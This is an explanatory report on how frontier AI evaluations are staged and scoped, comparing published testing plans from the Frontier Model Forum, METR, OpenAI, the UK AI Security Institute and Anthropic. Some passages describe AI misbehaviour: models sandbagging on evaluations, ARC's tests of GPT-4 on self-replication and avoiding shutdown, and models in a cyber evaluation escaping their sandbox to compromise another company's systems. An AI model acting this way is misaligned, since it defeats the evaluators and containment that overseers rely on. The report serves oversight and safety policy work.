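# Staging and scoping the evaluation of frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities

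## The decisions evaluators face before testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them during development and before release for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help cause severe harm. The usual examples are weapons development and serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on such risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

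Testing for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive, and no test plan covers everything a general-purpose model can do. Evaluators must therefore choose which harms to look at first, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, what result would justify spending more, and when to stop. They make many of these choices before running the first test, and those choices limit what they can conclude from the results.

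### Threat models and thresholds

A capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", according to Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Applying this criterion requires a threat model, which describes who could cause a given harm, by what steps, and which step the AI would make easier. The remaining steps matter as much as the one the AI helps with. For example, someone who learns from a model how uranium enrichment works still needs centrifuges to do it.

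OpenAI's framework contains threat models for three areas. In biology, the concern is that a model gives a novice with some basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. In cybersecurity, it is that a model lets an attacker work at a scale they previously couldn't, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The third threat, the automation of AI research, requires no malicious user. The model gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineering assistant, and the fear is that AI development eventually moves too fast for people to oversee.

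Each of these descriptions also marks a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two per area. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Because OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would suffice at Critical, its 2025 rule was to halt further development until it had. In biology, a model reaches High if it enables novices to make known agents. It reaches Critical if it enables experts to make dangerous new ones, or if it can complete the whole production cycle by itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

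Tests are imprecise and models improve between tests, so a developer may also set an alert threshold, a lower test result that gives warning before the model reaches the capability threshold. The gap between the two is the safety margin.

### Where the practice came from

Much of this goes back to the spring of 2023. In March OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), with a long appendix on the model's risks. The company had begun recruiting outside testers the previous August and ended up with more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. It described an iterative process of hypothesising which areas carry the most risk, testing those, and adjusting. It also acknowledged that most of the experts had academic or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably biased the work towards risks that academics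 and AI firms already had in mind.

The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group that is now a separate organisation called METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiring a human through the errand service TaskRabbit. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at the overall goal. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, whose longer context and better problem-solving were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. METR has since said, in *Clarifying METR's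 Auditing Role*, that this was an informal pilot, not an audit, and that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published two months after the GPT-4 report, proposed a general programme of testing for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life. It listed nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and self-proliferation. It also distinguished what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do, two questions that people often confuse. Dangerous-capability testing addresses the first. The researchers, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities, acknowledged that evaluation would not catch every extreme risk.

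### Kinds of test, roughly in order of cost

Automated question sets require the fewest resources of any test, and they mostly measure knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, has questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Evaluators can run such a set quickly and repeat it on every new version, so it is well suited to being a screening test, a low-resource and usually automated test used to decide whether more intensive testing is needed.

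Agent tasks test whether a model can reach a goal by using tools over many steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In METR's RE-Bench, it does research engineering, and evaluators compare its solutions with those of human experts. A program can often grade the results, but someone has to build the environment first, and each run takes longer.

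The next two methods, red teaming and uplift studies, need people. Red teaming is open-ended testing by experts who try to produce the harmful result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes it as dynamic, adversarial and interactive. During the GPT-4 work, red teamers put the same weapons-related questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model cut research time, in some cases by several hours. An uplift study makes this kind of comparison in a controlled experiment, measuring how well people do a task with and without the AI. It needs a control group and enough participants in each group to detect a difference.

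Two biology studies described by CSIS show why evaluators might fund the more realistic version. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-step work. The written exercise alone would have suggested much more danger than the laboratory trial did.

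This ordering is approximate. A long agent task with a large computing budget can cost more than an afternoon of a specialist's time, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes only between quick automated tests and slower ones that need human expertise. Developers combine the two kinds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated evaluations that keep pace with frequent releases, and expert-led "deep dives" that check whether the automated ones measure the right things.

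### Elicitation and the harness

A test score measures a model together with everything the evaluators put around it. The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. ARC's small program for GPT-4 was an early example. Elicitation is the broader work of getting a model's best possible performance through prompts, tools, training or computing budget.

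Both can change the result substantially. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step significantly improved its performance. Similarly, ARC's evaluators reported in *ARC Evals new report* (2023) that the quality of the harness and the prompts appeared to significantly affect what agents could do.

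Safety training complicates testing because a model that refuses a question gets the same mark as a model that cannot answer it. Some developers therefore keep a low-refusal version only for testing. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with crafted prompts or basic fine-tuning, so a score that includes refusals understates what those attackers could obtain. The Forum says elicitation should match what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve. That is sensible, but it means the adequacy of a test depends on the evaluators' guess about what those adversaries can do.

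### Staging and scope

Staging is the order in which evaluators run tests, and the results that lead from one test to the next. Scope is what a single round of testing covers. If a team uses a model's score on a virology quiz to decide whether to hire virologists, it is making a staging decision. Whether the model may search the web during the quiz is a scoping decision. One published staging plan has three steps, starting with comparison to older models and ending with simulation of a whole attack. Published plans also rely on triggers, which are conditions set in advance for starting, widening or repeating tests.

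Scope has at least seven dimensions, and the most obvious is which harms to test for. OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if the capability is measurable and has a plausible causal path to a harm that is severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate category for further research instead of tracking them. It also narrows its testing within a tracked category, giving priority to biological tests over chemical ones and using the biological results as the indicator for both.

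The choice of actor matters because what a model adds depends on what the actor already has. A state laboratory has equipment and staff that a novice lacks, so a trial with novices is weak evidence about what the model would add for experts.

Evaluators also have to decide which version of the model to test and which tools or other systems to connect to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 analysis concentrated on an early version with minimal safety measures and on the launch version. It left out the base model, which the experts had found hard to use, and explicitly excluded image capabilities and custom fine-tuning. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without tools, companion models and output filters. Some developers are trying to test snapshots taken during training and then check automatically that later changes stay small, though the Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider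 these techniques reliable.

Evaluators also decide how much effort a test will involve, including the number of attempts, the amount of computing, and whether fine-tuning is allowed. They must choose the test environment too. Safe tests cannot fully reproduce a classified network or an advanced laboratory, and CSIS argues that, after recent containment failures, evaluators should not try to reproduce them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

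The last dimension is when to test. Developers can test smaller predecessors before a training run and the model itself at intervals during training. They can test the finished model before their own staff use it, before the public does, and again afterwards, when users have found new applications or the developer has added tools.

### Three possible conclusions

At the end of a round, evaluators can conclude that a capability is present, that they have ruled it out, or that they cannot rule it out.

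The presence of a capability is the easiest thing to establish. According to *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods (Grey and Segerie, 2025), tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot definitively prove that it lacks one. A single clean success on a hard task shows that the model can do it, while a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the prompts, harness and budget used. Someone may later find a better prompt or release a better tool. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. An attacker may pair it with a second model that is strong where it is weak, or take a route to harm that no threat model covers.

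Even so, a success shows only that a model can do the tested task. Whether that task amounts to a dangerous capability depends on the threat model. The non-experts' virus protocols were real evidence of help with writing protocols, but much weaker evidence of help with producing a virus.

Ruling out a capability means concluding from evidence that a model lacks it, rather than merely not having seen it, and this requires an argument as well as test results. The Frontier Model Forum sets out a common one. In outline, experts identify a step that is essential to causing the harm, and tests show that novices using the model stay well below expert level at that step, so the harm remains out of their reach. The first premise is the weak point because experts can pick the wrong step. For example, a model that fails at devising novel biological threats might still help a weapons project in ways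 nobody tested. OpenAI made a ruling-out claim in April 2025, when it wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A more guarded conclusion was that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself, which seems about right given how little access ARC had.

The remaining verdict, that a capability level cannot be ruled out, has become important. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack given only a stated goal. OpenAI did not claim that Astra could do either.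 Its evaluations were preliminary, but the results were strong enough that it paused internal work on the model wherever stricter security controls were not yet in place, and continued testing.

A year earlier, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about biological and chemical risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It could not rule out that most of the models it examined belonged in its "yellow zone", an intermediate level of risk, and it wrote that any further claim would require detailed threat modelling and in-depth assessment. This kind of result leaves a developer to choose between paying for the next, more expensive test and paying for safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary, though OpenAI did some of both with Astra.

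## Published orders of testing, from quick screens to full simulations

Several organisations have published plans for which test to run first and what result justifies running the next. The most detailed is the Frontier Model Forum's report of April 2025. Others come from a developer, a government institute and an independent evaluator. All start with cheap automated tests and reserve the expensive ones for models that do well on those.

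These plans are evidence of what their writers intended to do or thought others should do. The Forum's report also describes existing practice, mainly among the Forum's members. But it rarely ties a practice to a particular company, and many of its sentences describe what developers "may" do, so readers can't tell how common any given step is.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

The Forum's least demanding step is the relative capability assessment. Evaluators give the new model the same benchmarks as an older model that the developer has already assessed, and compare the scores. Some benchmarks cover a relevant specialty, such as LAB-Bench for practical biology research or SWE-bench for software engineering. Others are general, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Evaluators include general benchmarks because broad ability tends to correlate with ability in dangerous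 specialties, and because they can reveal a jump in ability that narrower tests miss. A team may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores are close to a level of concern.

Testing can stop at this step if the new model is less capable than one the developer judged safe without any safeguards. It can also stop if the new model is about as capable as one the developer made safe with particular safeguards, provided that the new model gets similar ones. The second argument depends on how well the safeguards work, which the benchmark comparison doesn't test.

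If the new model beats every earlier reference model, whether it needs a fuller assessment depends on how close it might be to a capability threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real-world ability. A modest improvement far below the threshold needn't prompt one, since even a large measurement error wouldn't bring the model near the threshold, but a small gain close to it could reflect real progress towards a dangerous capability. Many developers also commit in advance to a fuller assessment after a set amount of improvement or time, however far the model is from the threshold. The Forum notes that developers may prefer to assess too many models fully, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

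When a model gains a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, experts may need to assess the model separately even if its benchmark scores are lower than its predecessor's. For example, the Forum would look closely at a new kind of input or output that could help someone doing laboratory work. A longer context window might need no extra testing if it gives an attacker nothing new. An unexpectedly low score can also justify more work, because the test setup may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

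This step takes days. The Forum considers it often sufficient for models behind the frontier and for those that improve only incrementally. The Forum also lists several weaknesses of benchmarks. They have only an indirect connection to real-world harm, and they ignore obstacles outside the model, such as restricted access to hazardous materials. Developers often do too little to check that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and different developers run the same benchmark in different ways. Finally, top models score close to the maximum on some benchmarks, so comparing their scores on those benchmarks reveals very little.

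### Looking for the missing skill

In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test whether a model can supply a skill that people now lack and need to cause severe harm. Experts first identify these skills, partly from historical cases. Evaluators then test the model for them with benchmarks, red teaming and sometimes controlled trials. In biology, they might give the model virology troubleshooting questions and compare its scores with those of professionals. In cybersecurity, they might test whether it can evade detection and hide who is behind an attack.

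Testing can stop after one clear failure, because an attacker would still lack the skill that the model can't supply. A model advances only if it succeeds at every bottleneck the experts have identified for the scenario. The developer may then add safeguards as a precaution, simulate the attack, or do both.

Evaluators risk picking the wrong skill, and they must also decide what score means the model has overcome the bottleneck. The Forum counts setting this cut-off among the most challenging parts of the exercise. For weapons, evaluators can start from human experts' performance and use earlier simulations to calibrate the cut-off. Where direct evidence is limited, they rely on expert judgement and add a safety margin.

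Prompts and tools keep improving after a release, so a developer may also treat a result as valid only for a limited period and set a date to reassess it.

The Forum estimates that evaluating a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the team receives it. During that time evaluators run automated and manual tests, analyse the results, consult experts, and sometimes go back to improve the elicitation. Early findings that need more investigation add time.

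### Simulating the attack

In a threat simulation, evaluators act out a substantial part of a threat scenario from end to end. They might run an uplift study in which biology novices carry out technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen. Or they might put the model in a software test environment and see whether it can find new vulnerabilities and combine them into a complete attack without human guidance. The advantage over a bottleneck assessment is that evaluators don't need to know beforehand which step is hardest.

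A developer can conclude that the risk is low enough if the model proves ineffective in the realistic setting, even if it did well on narrow tasks. It can also reach that conclusion if the model helps but the implied increase in risk is relatively small. The second argument requires quantifying that increase. Evaluators can do this by combining the uplift, the only quantity the experiment measures, with estimates of how many people might attempt the harm, how likely they are to pursue it, and how often they would succeed in real conditions. The Forum acknowledges that there is no consensus on method and that any approach involves significant judgement.

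There is no further, more expensive test. If the model performs well, the developer uses the results to estimate the risk and judge whether the proposed safeguards would be adequate.

Simulations can underestimate or overestimate the danger a model poses. A study may miss a real effect if it has too few participants or if its scenario differs slightly from the dangerous one, and evaluators often have to use harmless substitutes for the real task for legal and safety reasons. But the organisers may also make the task easier than a real attack by giving participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to obtain.

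The Forum gives no duration for a simulation. It calls these studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that running one for every model is feasible or even useful. It suggests running them periodically to assess the general level of risk, then applying the findings to representative models. If developers do this, a simulation becomes an occasional study, perhaps of a different model, that helps evaluators decide which scores on the less intensive tests should worry them, rather than the last test for a worrying model.

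The Forum treats the sequence as a conceptual framework and says that developers may run the steps in parallel or go back and forth between them. A developer might run an uplift study at any point, for instance to check whether a supposed bottleneck is real. Some developers put safeguards in place that should be adequate whatever the tests show, and finish the detailed assessment during a limited release. This saves time, but the later tests check a decision the developer has already acted on. The Forum also points out that being able to reverse a deployment helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

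### Models that skip the process

Many models never enter this sequence. Some developers exempt models below a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, though the Forum doesn't suggest a figure. Models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks and practical tasks also typically skip the process, and the Forum counts the early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk. If training plans might change, the model goes through the assessments. Researchers and evaluators also look for signs of a large jump in capability, such as plans for a flagship launch or an algorithmic improvement that gets more from the same computing power.

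The compute floor has an exception for models with specialised capabilities, and the Forum's example is a model trained primarily on biological sequence data. The exception is presumably there because compute and general benchmarks are proxies for broad ability, and can be poor indicators of what a specialised model can do. A small model of biological sequences might do badly on a general science exam, or be unable to take one, and still be useful for designing something dangerous.

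Exempting models because they are "well below frontier levels" becomes riskier as the frontier advances. When the best models were too weak to be dangerous, so was anything well below them. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so a model could be well behind it and still have reached the High threshold. Comparing that model with an older one that was safe without safeguards might reveal this, but a developer that exempts the model never makes the comparison.

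### A fixed line for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* avoids this problem by tying the line to a date. It is a template for companies whose models are substantially behind the best, with blanks for each company to fill in. METR uses the frontier of early 2024 as its example. A company that adopts the template treats a model as safe, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, only while three conditions hold:

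- The model scores below set levels on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores substantially lower than human experts and the frontier models of early 2024 on cheap benchmarks related to weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research.
- The company hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR adds that biological design tools may need evaluation beyond anything in the template.

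METR leaves the cut-off scores blank but supplies reference scores that show how strict they would have to be. On BioLP-Bench, one of its example biology benchmarks, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 model scored 33% and the older GPT-4o scored 20%. METR wants the cut-off significantly below both the experts and the reference models, which here means significantly below 20%. Reaching any cut-off on the list triggers the fuller measures, so false alarms are likely, but METR accepts them to err on the side of safety.

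In the fuller evaluation, the developer has to show what the model cannot do. Evaluators choose tasks that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to perform, and try to show that this model fails at them "robustly", meaning that it still fails after the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access might make. That effort includes fine-tuning on harmful tasks, using the best available prompts and tools, and having several copies work together. Even here, the developer can sometimes make a simpler argument by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of a model that has already been evaluated.

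An internal committee and an outside organisation then review the report and determine which capabilities the developer can rule out. For any it can't, the developer must add the required safeguards or halt development and deployment until it has. It therefore can't continue without those safeguards while it decides whether to pay for more tests.

Under the template, the developer also forecasts how much training compute would take a model past the threshold and shares the forecast with its chief executive and staff, who can then prepare for the more demanding stage. METR cautions that its measures for that stage may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models.

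### Scalable evaluations and deep dives at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", with deep dives. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test beforehand, a score it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives, which can include red teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by independent evaluators, provide additional evidence on whether it has.

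Every model covered by the framework goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment. In biology, these follow five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for example to order precursor materials over the internet.

Besides new flagship models, OpenAI's testing covers agents that only its staff will use, if they substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. OpenAI can also test an existing model again if it changes how people can use the model, for instance by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

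The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which has three options. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. It can find that the model hasn't crossed one, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. It can also recommend a deep dive if it needs more evidence. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

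A high score therefore doesn't automatically lead to a deep dive. The group can go straight to safeguards, which makes sense if they are ready and further testing would only delay them. But the group can also decide whether to run a deep dive when automated results suggest that a model may be near the Critical level, which is where an outsider would most want a firm rule.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the same order of tests. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The newer document is clearer about what an automated test can prove. Some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't show that it has. As in a bottleneck assessment, the tested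 skill is necessary for the harm but not sufficient. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

The newer framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence operations. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may address this risk better than evaluation before release, so a sequence of pre-release tests may not suit this kind of harm at all.

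More recently, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added an order based on where the model runs. The model moves from isolated research environments to use by employees and then to release, with a safety review before each move. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model. Covering the earlier stages addresses a gap in plans that concentrate on release, since a model that is good at breaking into computers can cause harm during testing.

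### How the UK institute chooses

A government evaluator also has to decide whose models to test. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. In its first year, it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general capability. One way to identify these is by training compute, which correlates with capability. The institute acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose risks.

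It tests some models before release, in cooperation with the companies, and others afterwards, partly as a baseline for judging new ones. It also described a more sophisticated schedule it hoped to reach. Evaluators would test a model when it passed the previous best on general benchmarks, after a significant change such as a new tool or longer context, and after outside developments such as the release of better agent software.

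The institute chooses risks with the greatest potential for harm, but also considers whether government has special expertise in the area and whether the work would duplicate others'. Its list covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, systems that act autonomously, effects on individuals and society, and the strength of safeguards. A serious risk could be absent because another organisation was already testing for it, so the list isn't a simple ranking of dangers by size.

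The institute's testing has three tiers:

- **Tier 1** consists of automated tests across many areas. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- **Tier 2** follows if Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in capability over the previous best. It adds elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, closer study of particular successes and failures, and some expert red teaming. It takes one to two weeks.
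- **Tier 3** is for significant jumps in capability or concerning results in Tier 2. It includes full red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, and can take several weeks.

The breadth of Tier 1 matters because a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, as the institute found. A low score in one area is poor evidence about the others. Red teaming goes deeper but covers less, and evaluators usually test each scenario only once.

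Running the three tiers one after another could easily take more than a month, and the institute calls rigorous testing on tight pre-release schedules a key challenge. To save time, it prepares its experiments and a draft of the report before it receives the model. The Forum is less sure about fixing the method this early, because evaluators often discover an experiment's limitations only while running it. The institute leaves some room for this by not fixing the final prompts and settings in advance. It was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier model similar enough to the one the company would release, though it regarded how similar the two models must be as an open scientific question.

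### The plans side by side

| Plan | First test | Condition for the next test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Benchmark comparison with an earlier model | The comparison can't show acceptable risk; later, no identified bottleneck remains | Varies; often designated decision-makers separate from the testers |
| METR | Cheap benchmarks with fixed cut-offs, plus a check on training data | The model reaches any cut-off, or has special chemical or biological training | An internal committee and an outside organisation |
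| OpenAI | Automated evaluations with indicative thresholds | The Safety Advisory Group needs more evidence | The group recommends; company leadership decides |
| AI Security Institute | Automated tests across many areas | Concerning or surprising results, or a significant jump in capability | The institute, for its own testing; it doesn't certify models as safe |

All of these plans are vulnerable to a poor first test, because a low score can end the testing. The institute says that Tier 1 has low accuracy and gives little confidence that the tests have reached the model's best performance. More careful elicitation comes in Tier 2, so a model that scores low only because of poor elicitation may never get that far. To reduce this risk, OpenAI puts more effort into the first stage, using the highest-capability settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never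 refuses. METR sets a very low cut-off, so that a model can underperform by some margin and still reach it. Whether either precaution is enough depends on how well quick tests predict the results of more intensive ones, which the institute leaves as an open question.

The institute sets the cut-offs by using studies of people working with and without AI to learn what level of capability should cause concern. It then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests. The Forum describes using threat simulations in the same way. So although each new model is given the automated test first, someone may already have had to run a human study or a simulation to find out what the test's score means.

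The plans are less definite about when the whole process must begin or be repeated. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union have also published triggers for this.

### Plans and practice

Readers can't tell from a published plan whether anyone followed it. The institute called its tiers a "work in progress", METR's template has blanks where the numbers should be, and OpenAI's advisory group has enough discretion that several different courses of action would comply with the framework.

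OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how hard compliance is to judge from outside. OpenAI followed its plan in part: after the preliminary results of early August 2026, it gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations, and on 1 September it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. But in April 2025 it had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the update as future work and called for an approach that went beyond the current framework. Any revision made before the decision on Astra must therefore have come in the two weeks between. The 2025 wording was an expectation rather than a promise, and OpenAI had meanwhile tightened its security and paused some training. Still, someone relying on the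 2025 plan would have expected OpenAI to update the framework first.

A company could also follow its plan exactly and still miss a dangerous model. If the first test wrongly clears a model, testing ends under the plan and the mistake goes unnoticed. The only way to find such errors is to run more thorough tests on some of the models that the quick ones have cleared. The Forum says developers may run evaluations outside their required schedule to check earlier findings, and OpenAI intends its deep dives partly as a check on its automated tests. But if OpenAI runs deep dives only on models with high scores, it can find false alarms but not the models it wrongly cleared.

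## Published rules for starting, widening and repeating tests

Developers and regulators have published triggers for starting, widening or repeating tests. They need these because a plan for the order of tests takes effect only once someone decides that a model needs testing, and because results go out of date as models change. Most developers and regulators combine several kinds of trigger, since each kind misses some cases that call for testing.

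### What a trigger can measure

Training compute is the easiest quantity to put in a rule. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and among similar models more compute has usually meant more capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under stricter rules, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But developers can improve a model with better algorithms, better data or more compute when it is used, and a count of training operations reflects none of these.

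Elapsed time is useful because it covers improvements that nobody knows how to measure, such as better prompts and harnesses. But it's a crude substitute for measuring them, since six months may bring almost no change or a great deal. A short interval can also leave evaluators too little time to test well.

A jump in test scores is more direct evidence of new capability, whatever caused it, but the size of the jump depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Suppose a developer runs a full assessment after every fourfold gain, then builds three models in a row that are each 1.7 times better than the one before. None of them reaches the trigger when compared with its immediate predecessor, but the third does when compared with the last fully assessed model, because 1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 is about 4.9.

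Evaluators have reason to test a model more often or more thoroughly when it is close to a capability threshold, since even a small improvement could take it past the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also allowed the official in charge of the policy to restrict further training of a model that was only just below a threshold. To judge how close a model is, evaluators have to know which test results correspond to the threshold. A model may also improve faster than they expect and pass the threshold before the next round of tests.

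A rule that triggers testing when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, relies on someone recognising that the ability is new and that it matters. That recognition can come late, as it did with step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3.

Wider access can make an unchanged model more dangerous because more people can misuse it or it can reach more systems. A developer might therefore test the model again before giving each new group of users access or publishing the weights. These triggers come too late to prevent harm during testing itself, such as the harm at Hugging Face.

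Finally, a suspiciously low result is a reason to repeat a test, in case the harness is faulty or the model is sandbagging. But evaluators can only recognize such a result if they know roughly what score to expect, because a model that underperforms slightly on every test looks like a slightly weaker model. In version 2.2, Anthropic required evaluators to check that results reflected the model's capabilities rather than problems with the test design, but it did not specify what score should count as suspicious.

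### Anthropic's fixed triggers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. That commitment depends on tests that give enough warning, so Anthropic set a three-month testing interval and a sixfold safety margin, which it called a "buffer". In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure.

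Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025. Under it, Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment, comparing a model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. It required a new comprehensive assessment in either of two situations:

- The model's performance on automated tests in risk-relevant areas had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

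The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at their discretion. If none of this applied, no further testing was necessary.

The Effective Compute trigger measures a jump in scores, not a count of arithmetic operations. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its Effective Compute has risen fourfold, even if the improvement came entirely from better algorithms. Anthropic described the measurement as an open research question and said the company might replace the metric. It used calendar time for later improvements because it couldn't estimate their effect more precisely.

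In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. It had to identify the most important threat models, provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't get sufficiently useful results from it. It also had to forecast informally how far scores would rise before the next comprehensive assessment. Ideally, Anthropic would finish the whole process within about a month of the trigger.

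If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold, even if the test results were inconclusive. It would strengthen the safeguards and test whether the model was also approaching the next higher threshold.

Version 2.2 also contained a less demanding way to rule out dangerous capability in AI research. As long as a model couldn't complete a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, Anthropic considered it unable to reach the research thresholds. Once a model could complete them, the company would begin testing for the thresholds themselves.

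### From test triggers to report dates

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, applies the fixed dates to Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model and include evaluations and other evidence of its capabilities. It must also cover models used only inside the company if their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research.

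Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could therefore be missing from Risk Reports for almost seven months, with up to a month until the current report comes out and six more until the next. Anthropic reduces this gap with separate analyses of individual models. It must publish one when it releases a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds above, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

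The fourfold trigger is gone, and Anthropic now decides what counts as "significantly" more capable. The baseline has also changed to include any model already analyzed in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. If Anthropic publishes such an analysis with every model, the baseline moves up each time, and a series of small improvements may never require a separate analysis. The Risk Reports should cover the accumulated change, but only when the next one is due.

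Anthropic also has more discretion over what it does when a model reaches a threshold. For each threshold, it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a sufficiently capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

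The new policy is more demanding in other respects. The deadline for analysing internal models lets outsiders learn about a risk before the model's release. Anthropic must also review its past decisions to use such models internally. It must obtain an external review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information readers need to assess the report's conclusions.

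### Reasons and objections

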